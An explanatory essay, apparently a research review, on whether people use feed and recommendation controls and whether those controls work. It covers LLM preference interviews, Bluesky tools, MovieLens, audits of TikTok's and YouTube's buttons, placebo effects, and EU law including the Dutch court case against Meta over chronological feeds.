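People who had the interview liked 56% of the posts in their new feed, up from 50% in their first one, and disliked 22%, down from 28%. Guided writing made no reliable difference. The interview took longer, but people didn't rate it as more mentally demanding, and they found it slightly less frustrating.

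The interviews helped most when people had left out something important. One person asked for live scores, injury reports and trade rumors without naming a sport, and the first feed was mostly about soccer. The interviewer asked which leagues mattered, and the person named American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts. But more detail could make a feed worse. Some people found the new feed repetitive, and one Star Wars fan got fewer Star Wars posts because the extra preferences had diluted the main one. The interviewer didn't know which posts were available, so it could encourage people to ask for posts that hardly existed.

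The interviewer also turned short answers into a long set of instructions, with examples of posts that deserved high, middling and low scores. Some of the improvement may have come from that drafting rather than from what people revealed. A useful comparison would be a model that expanded the first description without asking questions.

Follow-up questions have been less useful for predicting what people will do. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 293 homeowners to an interview about windows and doors with either fixed questions or a language model's follow-ups. The follow-ups uncovered more customer needs for the same budget. But transcripts of the longer conversations were no better for predicting how each person would respond to advertisements and other marketing.

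Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, got an even more discouraging result. A language model interviewed 46 people for about an hour each, and they then answered 25 questions about dilemmas with no correct answer. GPT-5 predicted 40.0% of their answers using the full interviews and 39.2% with no information about the person. Guessing the most common answer got 40.7%. The researchers had another model examine the errors, and in 85% of them it found nothing in the transcript that pointed to the person's choice over the others.

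The difference may come from what the interviewers asked. Su and colleagues' interviewer asked about broad subjects such as fears, coping and the person's life story, while Popowski and colleagues' interviewer asked about the feed it would help build. Su and colleagues suggest using short scenarios that closely resemble the decisions the system will face. Their own fixed questions about past compromises and broken rules were closer to this approach, but they didn't improve the predictions.

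Language models also have trouble finding out users' tastes. In *ReqElicitGym* (2026), models interviewed simulated users about software the users wanted and uncovered almost none of their style preferences. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) reports success rates that often approached 100% when simulated users volunteered their preferences, but describes such helpful users as unrealistic.

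### Building a feed with Bonsai and Pilot

Bonsai, a research system for Bluesky, starts from a written description and lets the person edit what the software makes of it. El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2026), in *Bonsai*, divide the work into four steps:

1. A language model turns the description into suggested sources and lists of things to include or limit, which the person can change.
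2. The software collects recent posts from those sources.
3. A language model scores each post from 0 to 10 for how well it fits, and the software removes those that score 0.
4. The software orders the rest by relevance, recency and popularity, using a balance that the person chooses from four presets.

The last step combines rankings instead of raw scores, as CTRL-Rec did in its experiments. The popularity score counts each like once, each reply twice and each repost three times, so choosing the "Trending" preset lets other people's engagement influence the feed again.

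Fifteen Bluesky users, nearly all of them academics, built 36 feeds with Bonsai and used them for a median of 11 days. Annotators checked posts from 14 feeds and judged that 70% were relevant, 16% were irrelevant, and Bonsai should have excluded 7%. Some users were glad that they could like or reply to a post without worrying about how that would change their feed. Four people put in substantial extra work and thought it was worthwhile, five settled for their first feed with few changes, and six were disappointed and either stopped using their feed or started another. One participant wanted more control without more work, saying "I'm very lazy and I want to be more in control".

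Researchers used Pilot, also for Bluesky, to study how people combine different controls. Ten participants tried three versions in sessions of about 75 minutes. The simplest version had buttons on each post for showing more or less like it. The middle version added filters for keywords and authors, written requests and a visible list of preferences that people could edit. The most complete version added matching by meaning, numerical weights, topic labels inside posts, explanations and an undo history. All three versions used the same ranking method.

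No participant settled on a single version for everything. Six set a general direction with the broader controls, then used the buttons on posts to refine the results as they read. Three kept filters for things they never wanted to see. Even in the fullest version, nine used the buttons and only four wrote a request, because the others had already got what they wanted in other ways.

More controls didn't always mean more effort. Four participants found a simpler version more demanding than a richer one, mainly because they had trouble predicting what the simpler version would do or fixing its mistakes. Participants disagreed about numerical weights. One set them more or less at random and thought the system should handle them, while another missed them when they were removed because pressing plus or minus was easier than thinking of a word. But more participants said the richer versions interfered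 with reading. One said this about the simplest version, three about the middle version and five about the fullest.

These are small, short studies of unusually technical users. They are more useful for showing how people approach the task than for estimating how many would do it.

### Why the answers change

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that a person has a settled value for each item and reports it with some noise. If people form their preferences while answering, there may be no settled value to find. One of Li and colleagues' participants wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. In Popowski and colleagues' study, people who had been interviewed gave lower ratings even to the posts from their original description, perhaps because thinking about what they wanted had made them harder to please.

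Answers also depend on how a question presents the options. *Utility Engineering* recommends asking each question with the options in both orders and combining the answers to correct for the effect of order. Changes of scenario are harder to correct for. Su and colleagues included five pairs of questions that presented the same trade-off in different ways, and people took the same position on only 33% of the pairs, compared with about 29% if they had answered at random. Some pairs changed the situation as well as the wording, so people may have had good reasons to answer differently, but a system that asked only one question from each pair would not have detected the difference.

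Some wants are hard to put into words. A Bonsai user who struggled to describe a good feed quoted a Supreme Court justice's line about pornography, "I know it when I see it". A Pilot user wanted opinion articles but couldn't find a keyword for them, since "No one's going to officially say the word op-ed". Six Pilot users wanted more variety, balance or surprise, but none of the versions let them ask for it directly.

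People may also know what they want but be reluctant to say it. One Bonsai user wanted to see less about a political conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to write that down when other people had to live through the conflict. A system that relied only on written requests would not learn of that wish.

### Correcting a result

The best reply to these problems is that people don't need to describe their preferences perfectly if they can see the result and change it. Recognizing a bad feed is easier than specifying a good one in advance. For example, a Pilot user excluded a dietary term by keyword and found the feed empty. Switching the rule to match by meaning brought the posts back and showed the user that they had wanted to remove a kind of post, not every mention of the word.

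This works only for mistakes that people can see. People will notice an empty feed, but they can easily miss a filter that wrongly removes one good post in ten, so Pilot's fullest version marks hidden posts and shows how much each rule removes. Bonsai users could usually connect a post to something they had asked for, but had trouble finding out which source it came from, so they didn't always know what to edit. Even when people see a mistake and know how to correct it, they may decide not to bother, as three Pilot users did.

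People also have to revisit their corrections. Seven Pilot users expected to press the buttons on posts all the time but to open their list of preferences only every week or two. One predicted that their own quick reactions would gradually make the feed worse, and that they would have to go back to the list to fix it.

A feed can learn from its mistakes because a bad post wastes only a few seconds of a person's time. An assistant that sends a message or turns down an invitation on someone's behalf may be unable to undo a mistake. Su and colleagues advise against letting such agents make choices about values without checking with the person first.

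## Do people use the controls, and what do they change?

Most people don't use the controls. At the industry workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, most platforms reported that at most a few percent of their users actively used any ranking control other than following accounts. Milli, Belli and Hardt estimated in 2022 that between 1% and 10% of Twitter's users opted out of its ranked feed.

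Even 1% of a billion users is 10 million people, and their clicks can change what everyone else sees. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2022 Facebook analysis in which people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Facebook then trained a model on light negative feedback, such as clicks on the X in the corner of a post, and used its predictions in ranking. People's survey ratings of whether posts were worth their time rose by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%.

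The workshop figures may also miss people who used a control once and were satisfied. Someone who muted a word three years ago still has a feed without it, but a platform that counts only the people who used the mute setting this month would leave them out.

Newer controls may do better if people can find them. When Instagram opened Your Algorithm to English speakers worldwide, a trade journalist at Social Media Today predicted, without data, that most people wouldn't use it because they want such options mainly for reassurance. Instagram seems to think the feature's location matters. Besides the shortcuts for opening it, the company is prototyping buttons under each Reel to ask for more or fewer like it, according to The Next Web's *Instagram wants to make algorithm customisation a core part of the app* (2026). Workshop participants had tried similar things, such as introducing people to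 the settings when they join or prompting them during a session. On one platform, this raised participation as much as tenfold. But if 0.5% of people used a control before, a tenfold increase would still leave 95% not using it.

### What happens when the default changes

An internal Meta document from 2021, which Massachusetts quoted in a lawsuit against the company, compared two defaults for like counts. When people had to opt in to hiding the counts, 0.72% did. When Meta hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden, almost 50 times the opt-in share.

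But the second figure also means that about 65% of people turned the counts back on, which is far more activity than "people don't use settings" would suggest. If the two groups were otherwise alike, they divide roughly like this:

- 65% wanted to see like counts enough to change the setting;
- 0.7% wanted to hide them enough to change the setting;
- 34% kept whatever Meta gave them.

We therefore can't tell from the opt-in figure how many people would like the counts hidden. The share could be under 1% or as high as 35%, depending on what the people who did nothing would have preferred. The comparison also depends on how Meta presented the two versions. A notice saying that like counts had disappeared would make the setting much easier to find.

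Ranking defaults probably last longer than this one did, because people can see that a like count is missing but not that the weight on comments is 10 instead of 2. A company that wants to offer a choice without changing much can make the new option opt-in, then cite the low uptake as evidence that people prefer the old one.

### Film fans with a choice of algorithm

Two experiments on MovieLens, the film-rating site whose data CTRL-Rec's researchers used, show what people do when a control is easy to find and takes effect immediately. In November 2014, the site launched a new version with four recommendation algorithms. Ekstrand, Kluver and colleagues followed 3,005 existing users until the end of March 2015 (*Letting Users Choose Recommender Algorithms*, 2015).

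The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three algorithms. The simplest, a baseline, used average ratings. The second looked for films with rating patterns similar to those of films the person had rated. The third, known as SVD, represented each person and film as a list of 50 numbers and matched them. People could also switch to a fourth, based on groups of films they had picked. The algorithms had code names such as "Peasant" and "Wizard" to hide the technical details. Everyone saw a notice about the choice and where to find the control, at the top of the page.

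About a quarter of users, 748 people, switched at least once. Of these, 539 (18% of everyone in the study) ended up with a different algorithm from the one they started with. SVD was the most popular final choice among people who switched, closely followed by the second algorithm. The researchers tried to predict individual choices from the age of people's accounts, the number and variety of films they had rated, and the properties of their recommendations. None of these helped much beyond knowing which algorithms were popular overall, so the choice gave the site information that it couldn't work out from its existing records.

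People typically experimented briefly, then stopped. Half of those who switched made their first change within ten minutes and their last within 18 hours. The median was three changes, although one person made 7,296. About 44% used the control only in their first session, and half of that group came back for at least two more sessions without using it again. Monthly usage counts would soon fail to distinguish many of these people from those who had no interest in the control.

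MovieLens users were unusually committed. Their median account was about four and a half years old, and regular users of a film site may enjoy comparing algorithms more than most people do. Users who switched algorithms were more likely to sign in again at least a week later (83%, against 55% of the others), but Ekstrand and colleagues warn that the control may not have caused this. Keen users were probably more likely both to try it and to return.

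In the other experiment, people could press a button to make their recommendations more or less popular and see the new list at once. *Putting Users in Control of Their Recommendations* (Harper et al., 2015) reports that people thought their adjusted lists fit their preferences better and were more useful for finding films to watch. Most wanted more popular films, but a minority wanted more obscure ones. Some kept their lists much as they were, and others replaced their top recommendations entirely. If MovieLens had given everyone more popular films, it would have pleased the majority but made the recommendations worse for the minority.

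### Ranking a feed by values

The sliders in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* were more ambitious than a control for popularity. They ranked posts from X by 19 of Schwartz's basic values, such as caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. In Schwartz's theory, some values support each other and others conflict, so someone who strongly favors independent thought will tend to care less about tradition.

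OpenAI's GPT-4o read each post, including its images and links, and scored it from 0 to 6 on every value. A 0 meant the post contradicted the value or didn't express it, and a 6 meant the post expressed it strongly. The researchers checked the scores against 4,562 posts that at least four people had labeled. GPT-4o's scores differed from the average human score by 0.95 points, slightly less than the 1.07 points by which one person typically differed from the others.

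People then set a weight for each value with a slider from −1 to 1. The software calculated the usual weighted sum, using these scores instead of predicted reactions. For example, someone could set caring to 1 and power to −0.5 and leave everything else at 0.

| Post | Caring | Power | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbors help after a flood | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| A mayor orders shelters to open | 4 | 4 | 4 − 2 = 2 |
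| A weather report | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A boast about a hostile takeover | 0 | 6 | −3 |

Because the scale stops at 0, the software can't distinguish a post that attacks a value from one that has nothing to do with it. A cruel post with no other values in it would tie with a weather report, and the software would keep the two in X's original order. Turning tradition down to −1 lowers posts that support it, but doesn't raise posts that criticize it.

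The researchers first tested whether people could recognize a feed ranked by one of their values. In March 2025, 141 Americans saw pairs of unlabeled feeds made from posts in their own X feeds. In each pair, one feed kept X's order and the other ranked posts by a value the person had rated highly in a questionnaire. People identified the value-ranked feed 76% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Nature, caring and equality were easy to recognize, but people did no better than chance when the value was respect for others, which the researchers defined as avoiding upsetting or harming people.

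In July 2025, another 250 people set the sliders themselves. Depending on their group, they could move up to one, two, three, four, five or all 19 sliders, and watch the feed change as they did. Those who changed one slider later recognized their feed 73% of the time, compared with 62% for those who changed more than one. Recognition didn't fall much further as people changed more sliders.

For the 47 people who could move every slider, the researchers measured how strongly each value appeared in the new feed, giving more weight to posts near the top. The biggest possible increase for any value was 42.4.

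| Group of values | Examples | Average change per value |
|---|---|---|
| Selflessness | Caring, equality, tolerance | +4.5 |
| Openness to change | Independent thought, novelty | +3.8 |
| Stability | Tradition, lawfulness, safety | +1.3 |
| Personal growth | Achievement, power, wealth | +1.3 |

The plus signs show changes in the feeds, not slider positions, so participants may still have turned some values down. Adding up scores favors posts that express several values over posts that express none, and this raised all four groups. The differences between groups are more informative. X's own order had given the most prominence to pleasure and novelty, and much less to values concerned with other people. Participants' settings increased the values concerned with other people, but they also increased openness to change, the group that includes novelty, so participants weren't simply rejecting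 what X had been showing them.

People's slider settings tended to match their questionnaire answers, with an average correlation of 0.39. This is some evidence that they moved the sliders for a reason. However, everyone had answered 57 questions about their values just beforehand, which may have encouraged them to be consistent.

The new order had almost no relationship to X's. On a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse, the average was 0.06. This is weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that current algorithms don't reflect the values people want to see. Their formula ignored X's ranking except to break ties, and shuffling the posts at random would also give an average of about 0.

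The experiments also didn't measure whether people preferred their new feeds or would keep using them. Participants were paid volunteers, those with sliders had to move at least one, and the study lasted a single session. In Dokoupil and colleagues' study, people gave lower ratings to the film lists that used their own settings. Someone could likewise recognize a feed full of caring and tolerance as what they had asked for and still return to the old one after a week.

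### Feeds that people did not choose

There is much more evidence about long-term effects when a platform chooses the setting. Several companies have given randomly selected users a mostly chronological feed and compared them with people who kept the usual ranking. Guess and colleagues reported the best-known experiments, run on Facebook and Instagram in 2020, in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023). Cunningham and colleagues collected the results along with those of other trials.

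| Experiment | Effect on use | Effect on content |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, reported in 2018 | 3% less time after 10 days, and still falling | Not given |
| Facebook, 2020 | 20% less time on average over three months | Share from untrustworthy sources up 70% |
| Instagram, 2020 | 10% less time on average over three months | Share from untrustworthy sources up 20% |
| Twitter, from 2016 | About 38% fewer posts seen per day | Rate of "marginally abusive" posts up about 8% |

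The increases in the last column are relative, so if untrustworthy sources had supplied 2% of what a Facebook user saw, a 70% increase would bring that to 3.4%. The companies' usual rankings also included terms that demoted low-quality posts, and switching to chronological order removed or weakened these along with the engagement predictions, so the increases don't show that engagement is a good guide to quality. A feed that dropped the engagement predictions but kept the quality terms might have had different results.

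Large changes to ranking have had little measurable effect on people's attitudes. Cunningham and colleagues report that these changes typically moved broad measures, such as well-being and political polarization, by less than 0.05 standard deviations over six weeks. A change of 0.05 standard deviations would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Small effects on individuals over a few weeks don't rule out larger effects on a society over several years, particularly if publishers and politicians adapt to the ranking.

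Constantin (2026) reports in *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm* that Adam Mosseri warned Australian journalists that engagement can fall by as much as 50% on a chronological feed. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 10% fall in 2020, because Mosseri gave an upper figure for engagement, while the experiment measured average time spent. Instagram also relies much more on recommendations than it used to. Constantin points out that Australia's proposed law treats time spent on platforms as part of the harm, so legislators wanted the fall that Mosseri warned about.

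Lower use could mean that people found the feed boring or found it easier to put down. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, removing "moreish" content shortens sessions and makes people better off. Mosseri also said that satisfaction scores drop sharply, which would be a better objection than lost engagement. Such a drop would be unusually large. Companies at the workshop that used satisfaction surveys agreed that most ranking changes moved the scores too little to detect, though they had occasionally seen bigger effects.

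His explanation is at least plausible. He says chronological feeds fill up with posts from companies, brands and publishers because ordering posts by time favors whoever posts most. Constantin replies that these accounts post so much because the ranked feed rewarded them for it. In that case, they might post less if everyone switched to a chronological feed, but one person who switched alone would still get all their posts.

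Assigning a feed at random gives a reliable estimate of its average effect, but that average includes people who would never have chosen it. A chronological feed may suit someone who follows 30 friends but be useless to someone who follows 2,000 accounts. To learn what the feed does for people who want it, a platform could let everyone try both versions for a month and then ask them to choose. It could then randomly delay the switch for half of those who chose the chronological feed and compare the two halves.

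### Why so many people do nothing

Low use has at least four possible explanations, and they predict different things about what would increase it.

| Explanation | What should increase use |
|---|---|
| People are content with their feed | Making the feed worse |
| They don't know about the control | Telling them |
| It takes too much effort | Making it quicker or simpler |
| They have learned to expect controls to fail | Showing an effect immediately |

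The MovieLens study tests the first explanation, because it randomly assigned some people a worse recommender. The reported percentages imply that about 304 of the people who switched had started with the baseline, 246 with the second algorithm and 197 with SVD. If the three groups were about the same size, roughly 30%, 25% and 20% of them switched. People with weaker recommendations were more likely to switch, so contentment explains part of the difference.

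But about 70% of the baseline group never switched, and the baseline was much less popular than SVD or the second algorithm among people who had tried alternatives. Those who stayed may have had different tastes or cared less about recommendations. If not, many of them would probably have preferred another algorithm, and may have been content with the baseline only because they hadn't tried one.

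Everyone on MovieLens got a notice, so not knowing about the controls can't fully explain the results there. Some people may have dismissed the notice without reading it, and the site's logs didn't record how many opened the menu and decided not to change anything. On large platforms, the tenfold increase from making controls prominent is consistent with people not knowing about a setting and with finding it taking too much effort, because a prompt tells them the setting exists and saves them from looking for it. A platform could test these explanations separately by telling one group about the setting without giving them a shortcut, and giving another group a shortcut.

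Other evidence suggests that effort discourages people from using controls. Cunningham and colleagues quote Meta's internal research from 2022, in which young users rarely changed their settings and described trying to change their notifications as "overwhelming". In the study of values, some people who had all 19 sliders also felt overwhelmed, while some who could move only a few were frustrated by the limit. Average ratings of effort didn't differ significantly between the groups. But these participants were paid for their time and taken straight to the sliders, so they didn't have to find the control or decide whether it was worth using.

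People may also want a control that the platform doesn't offer. When Mosseri previewed the new ways to open Your Algorithm, the most popular replies were requests for Instagram to show users posts from people they follow, according to The Next Web. Engadget had found that Your Algorithm couldn't do this. Someone who opens the feature, finds only topics and leaves would look uninterested in control. But the people who reply to Mosseri aren't typical users, and Twitter's low opt-out rate suggests that many people who like the idea of a chronological feed don't use one when they can.

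Australia may soon provide a better test, under a government plan that would require platforms to notify new and existing users and offer them a choice of default feed (Associated Press, 2026, *Australian social media users to be offered choice to opt out*). Communications minister Annika Wells argues that platforms design their feeds for engagement and attachment instead of well-being, and that people should be able to choose a feed of friends and creators they follow (Hutchinson, 2026, *Australia’s proposed algorithmic opt-out gets pushback*). On November 24, the government made a deal with the Australian Greens to support an amended bill (Hutchinson, 2026, *Australian government moves ahead with algorithm opt-out legislation*).

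If the bill becomes law, nearly everyone will know about the choice and few will have to search for it. If 40% of people then choose the feed of followed accounts, it would seem that use was low until now mainly because people didn't know about the option or found it too much effort. If only 5% do, it is more likely that people were content with the feed they had. The result will also depend on the wording of the notice and on what happens to people who close it without answering, which could affect a third of users, judging by Meta's experience with like counts.

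To test the fourth explanation, that people have tried controls and given up on them, a platform would have to follow the same people over time and see whether they stop using a control after it has improved their feed or after it has changed nothing. The notice won't provide much evidence about this, and opinion surveys wouldn't settle it, because people can believe a button is useless without ever having pressed it. On MovieLens, a new list appeared as soon as someone switched, and people typically looked at just one page before switching again. The effect of pressing "not interested" on a video is harder to see, because the person has to notice over the following days that similar videos have stopped appearing. People may therefore stop using the button even if it works, as well as when they can see that it doesn't.

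## Do the controls work, and must platforms honour them?

People can't tell from their own feed whether a "not interested" button works, because they never see the feed they would have had without pressing it. Similar videos might keep appearing even if the button has halved their number, or they might stop appearing only because they have gone out of fashion. Researchers therefore need a second feed for comparison. One team got this by copying TikTok accounts and making the copies behave differently. Another gave thousands of YouTube users identical buttons and randomly varied what the buttons did.

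### Copies of a TikTok account

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, ran TikTok's app on simulated Android phones and used software to swipe. Each account searched for one topic (cooking, fitness or sports betting) and watched 25 of the results. It then went through 200 videos in the For You feed, TikTok's home screen, watching any on its topic and skipping the rest within two seconds. The cooking account was shown 89 cooking videos, compared with 17 for an account that skipped everything. The sports betting account was shown 89 videos on its topic and the fitness account 76, compared with 3 each for accounts that skipped everything.

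The researchers then cloned the accounts. They recorded the messages sent to TikTok's servers about what an account had watched, changed them to look as if they came from a new account, and sent them again. TikTok treated the new account as if it had watched the same videos. In a test using cooking videos, TikTok showed four clones and the original similar amounts of cooking in their next 200 videos, and showed all five far more than accounts with no history.

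In the first test, clones of a cooking account went through another 200 videos each, with two clones for each behavior.

| What the clones did with cooking videos | Cooking as a share of their feed |
|---|---|
| Kept watching | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Marked them "Not Interested" | 4.75% |

The 4.75% amounts to 19 videos out of 400, so each account needed only about ten presses of the button. That reduced cooking videos to a level the researchers couldn't reliably distinguish from an unpersonalized feed. But real users first have to find the button, which TikTok puts in the Share menu or behind a long press on the video.

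The main experiment compared the button with skipping in fifteen runs, five for each topic. In ten runs, the button reduced videos on the topic significantly more than skipping did. The other five showed no reliable difference. The accounts that used the button watched each video before rejecting it, so the rejection had to outweigh the interest signalled by watching. Someone who rejected videos without watching them first might get a stronger effect.

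In each run, one clone that had been skipping and one that had been pressing the button then started watching the topic again, while their twins kept skipping or pressing the button. The researchers counted a relapse if the account that started watching again got significantly more videos on the topic than its twin.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
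| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The button's effect lasted better, with 5 relapses in 15 runs against 11 for skipping. Some of that advantage may come from the test being short. An account can only go back to watching betting videos if some appear, and after a successful rejection there may be very few in the next 200 videos.

A relapse isn't clearly a fault. Someone who rejected cooking videos during a diet and wants them back afterwards would be annoyed if the button still applied, but someone trying to stop gambling would want it to hold even if they watched a betting clip in a weak moment. TikTok records similar behavior in both cases, which is the problem Kleinberg and colleagues describe with their bowl of chips. The experiment doesn't show what watching a single clip would do, because its accounts went back to watching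 every video on the topic.

Simulated users also differ from real ones in ways that could push the results in either direction. Each had one interest, never liked, shared or followed anything, and rejected unwanted videos with perfect consistency. They didn't take up a new interest that could have displaced the old one, as a real person might. They had watched only a few hundred videos, and ten rejections may have less effect on an account with several years of history. GPT-3.5 classified the videos by topic from their text, and it missed about a fifth of the cooking videos when checked against human judges, so the cooking figures are probably a little low.

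Results like these can also go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) repeated earlier experiments more than three years later. Following an account had originally influenced the feed most, but in the repeat watching videos had the most influence, and the follow button on TikTok's website didn't seem to work even for ordinary accounts. The researchers also found signs that TikTok sometimes ignored likes and follows from their bots. If TikTok also discounted some of the rejections in the cloning experiment, the button used to make them may do more for real people than that experiment suggests.

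### Mozilla's YouTube experiment

The YouTube experiment used real people, but it is more than four years old. It ran from December 2021 to June 2022, and Mozilla's *Does this button work?* reports results from 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension. The extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube, and according to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, a random draw determined what the button did. Depending on the group, it sent YouTube a dislike, "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel", an instruction to remove the video from the watch history or, for the control group, nothing. A sixth group had no button.

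Mozilla paired each rejected video with the videos YouTube recommended afterwards, and research assistants judged whether the videos in each pair were too similar. Tubefilter reported the rates for each group, rounded to whole numbers.

| What the button sent | Pairs judged too similar | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39% | – |
| "Not interested" | 35% | 11% |
| Dislike | 35% | 12% |
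| Remove from watch history | 28% | 29% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 22% | 43% |

The rates in the middle column are much higher than people would see in daily use, because the assistants mostly judged pairs that a model had selected to include many likely matches. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* puts the control group's rate across all pairs at about 2.3%. If the 43% reduction also held across all pairs, a person who rejected a video would see about 13 similar ones in the next 1,000 recommendations instead of 23. With "Not interested", they would see about 20.

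YouTube replied that its controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints" because doing so could create echo chambers, according to 9to5Google. That is a reasonable defense of a weak "Not interested" button, since someone who rejects one video about Ukraine may still want news of the war. Mozilla accepted that one press shouldn't necessarily suppress a whole subject. But the defense doesn't cover "Don't recommend channel", which targets a single channel. Recommendations from the rejected video's channel fell sharply, from 0.4% to 0.1%, but they should have stopped. Some people may have gone back to the channel through a search, which YouTube could have interpreted as a change of mind. Mozilla thought this unlikely to explain every case.

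Kaplan and colleagues' experiment tested something closer to persistent use of TikTok's button, and Mozilla's tested something closer to occasional use of YouTube's, so the difference in results doesn't show that TikTok's button works eight times as well. The TikTok accounts rejected every video on a topic that had recently filled much of their feed. The 6,147 Mozilla volunteers who rejected any videos rejected about five each, on any subject, and went on using YouTube as they liked.

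Neither experiment tested the written requests that several platforms now accept. Cloning accounts would suit this test well, since one copy could make the request while the other did nothing.

### Feeling in control

Having a control may make people feel better even when they can't see what it does. In *The illusion of control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) studied settings for social media feeds through interviews and an online experiment. Viewers were more satisfied with their feeds when a setting was present, whether it worked or behaved randomly. When the results weren't what they expected, they often blamed themselves, even if the setting was random. The researchers also asked how people managed their real feeds. Using the platforms' own controls made little difference to satisfaction, and many people relied on tricks such as scrolling quickly past things they disliked.

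In the online experiment, a fake slider for adjusting the popularity of posts raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025), a later and larger study, found a much smaller effect. In it, 762 American adults browsed a Twitter feed for a minute. Some got a working popularity slider, some an identical-looking one that showed random selections, and some no setting. Others got a button that only swapped the first two threads, to test whether people enjoy clicking for its own sake.

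Offering a setting raised satisfaction by only about 0.13 points on the same scale, and very probably by less than 0.45. The benefit went to people who used a slider, which fewer than a third did. Using the fake slider raised the estimated chance of feeling in control from 8% to 12%, and the working slider did no better. Follow-up experiments with 123 Twitter users, designed to be more like the 2018 study, also found a small effect. Kristen Vaccaro co-wrote both studies, so this partly corrects her own earlier result.

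Research outside social media suggests the same. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* describes 17 experiments with 10,825 people. Having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get what they wanted unless it actually improved their chances.

This matters for the CTRL-Rec trial, in which adding a box for written requests raised satisfaction with film recommendations by 0.8 points. A placebo effect as large as the one in the 2018 study could explain the whole increase, but one as small as Hsu and colleagues estimated could explain only a small part. A third group with a text box that did nothing would have shown how much of the increase was placebo. The share of films that people had already seen also fell, which is better evidence that the box worked because it doesn't depend on how anyone felt.

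Feeling in control can still matter for its own sake. In an experiment with 161 people, explaining how a recommender worked did not by itself give them a sense of agency, and may have left them feeling more powerless than just seeing the results. Combining the explanation with controls helped, especially when the controls directly changed what people saw. In another experiment, *Out of control?*, 248 people used a news recommender, and those with settings felt more in control but no more satisfied. We can't tell from either result how far a platform's own settings change its feed.

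People can also conclude that a working control is useless. Many of the 2,758 people Mozilla surveyed felt that YouTube's controls changed nothing, and Mozilla's headline conclusion was that they were right. Yet in Mozilla's own experiment, at least one control, "Don't recommend channel", reduced similar recommendations. Few people would notice a drop from 23 similar videos in 1,000 to 13 without counting. Similar videos also became rarer over time in Mozilla's control group, so someone whose button did nothing could easily have thought it was slowly taking effect.

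### What European law requires

A platform may be free to give a "not interested" button very little weight, but European law gives people a more specific right to a feed that doesn't use a profile of them. Three articles of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) are relevant:

- **Article 27** requires online platforms, except small companies, to explain the main factors in their recommendations and any options for changing them. If there are several ways of ordering the feed, people must be able to switch at any time, using a function that is directly and easily accessible where the ranked items appear.
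- **Article 38** requires the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one option for each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. Profiling means using personal data automatically to assess or predict things about someone, such as their interests.
- **Article 25** bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate people, or that otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions.

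None of these articles requires a button or a written request to have a minimum effect. Article 38 also doesn't let people choose the objective. A platform could comply with it by showing everyone in a country the posts with the most comments, which would use no profiles but might still put the quarrel above the tutorial.

The articles also don't state how long a choice must last, and a Dutch court has had to decide. Facebook and Instagram already had feeds without profiling, but the apps returned to the profiled feed when people reopened them or moved to another section. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta shortly before the national election of October 29, 2025. According to Reuters' *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds* (2026), the group argued that public debate suffers when people can't be sure which posts they are seeing and why.

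On October 2, the Amsterdam District Court found that Meta had broken the DSA and ordered it to preserve people's choices (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right*). Fabbri (2026) sets out the reasoning in *Ineffective by design*. Choosing a feed without profiling takes a deliberate act, and the court did not accept that people deliberately undo that choice by moving to another part of the app. Making them choose again at every visit would wear them down, which the court called "choice fatigue" and considered contrary to Article 25 as well. The court also ordered Meta to make the option easy to reach in several places, including the Reels sections of both platforms.

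Meta argued that the changes would take at least six to twelve months, and that any order should end with the election, which was less than a month away. If the court had accepted both arguments, the order would have expired before Meta made the changes. Meta later told the court that it had introduced them on January 6, 2026, about three months after the ruling, although around 4% of users would have to wait until mid-March because of technical problems.

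The appeal did not settle whether Meta had broken the DSA. Meta dropped its objections to that finding, saying it would contest it in a full trial, and argued mainly about urgency. *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's judgment of March 10, upheld the orders and raised the maximum penalty from €5 million to €10 million, which Meta would reach after 100 days of non-compliance at €100,000 a day. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million.

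The appeal judges also rejected a complaint that Instagram marks the alternative feed only with a small "v" beside "For You". They reasoned that people generally recognize the symbol as the sign for a drop-down menu. They didn't decide whether Meta may remove useful functions from the feed that doesn't use profiling, because Bits of Freedom hadn't made a formal claim about it. Removing them could matter a great deal, because many people will switch back to the profiled feed if the app remembers their choice but makes the chosen feed worse to use.

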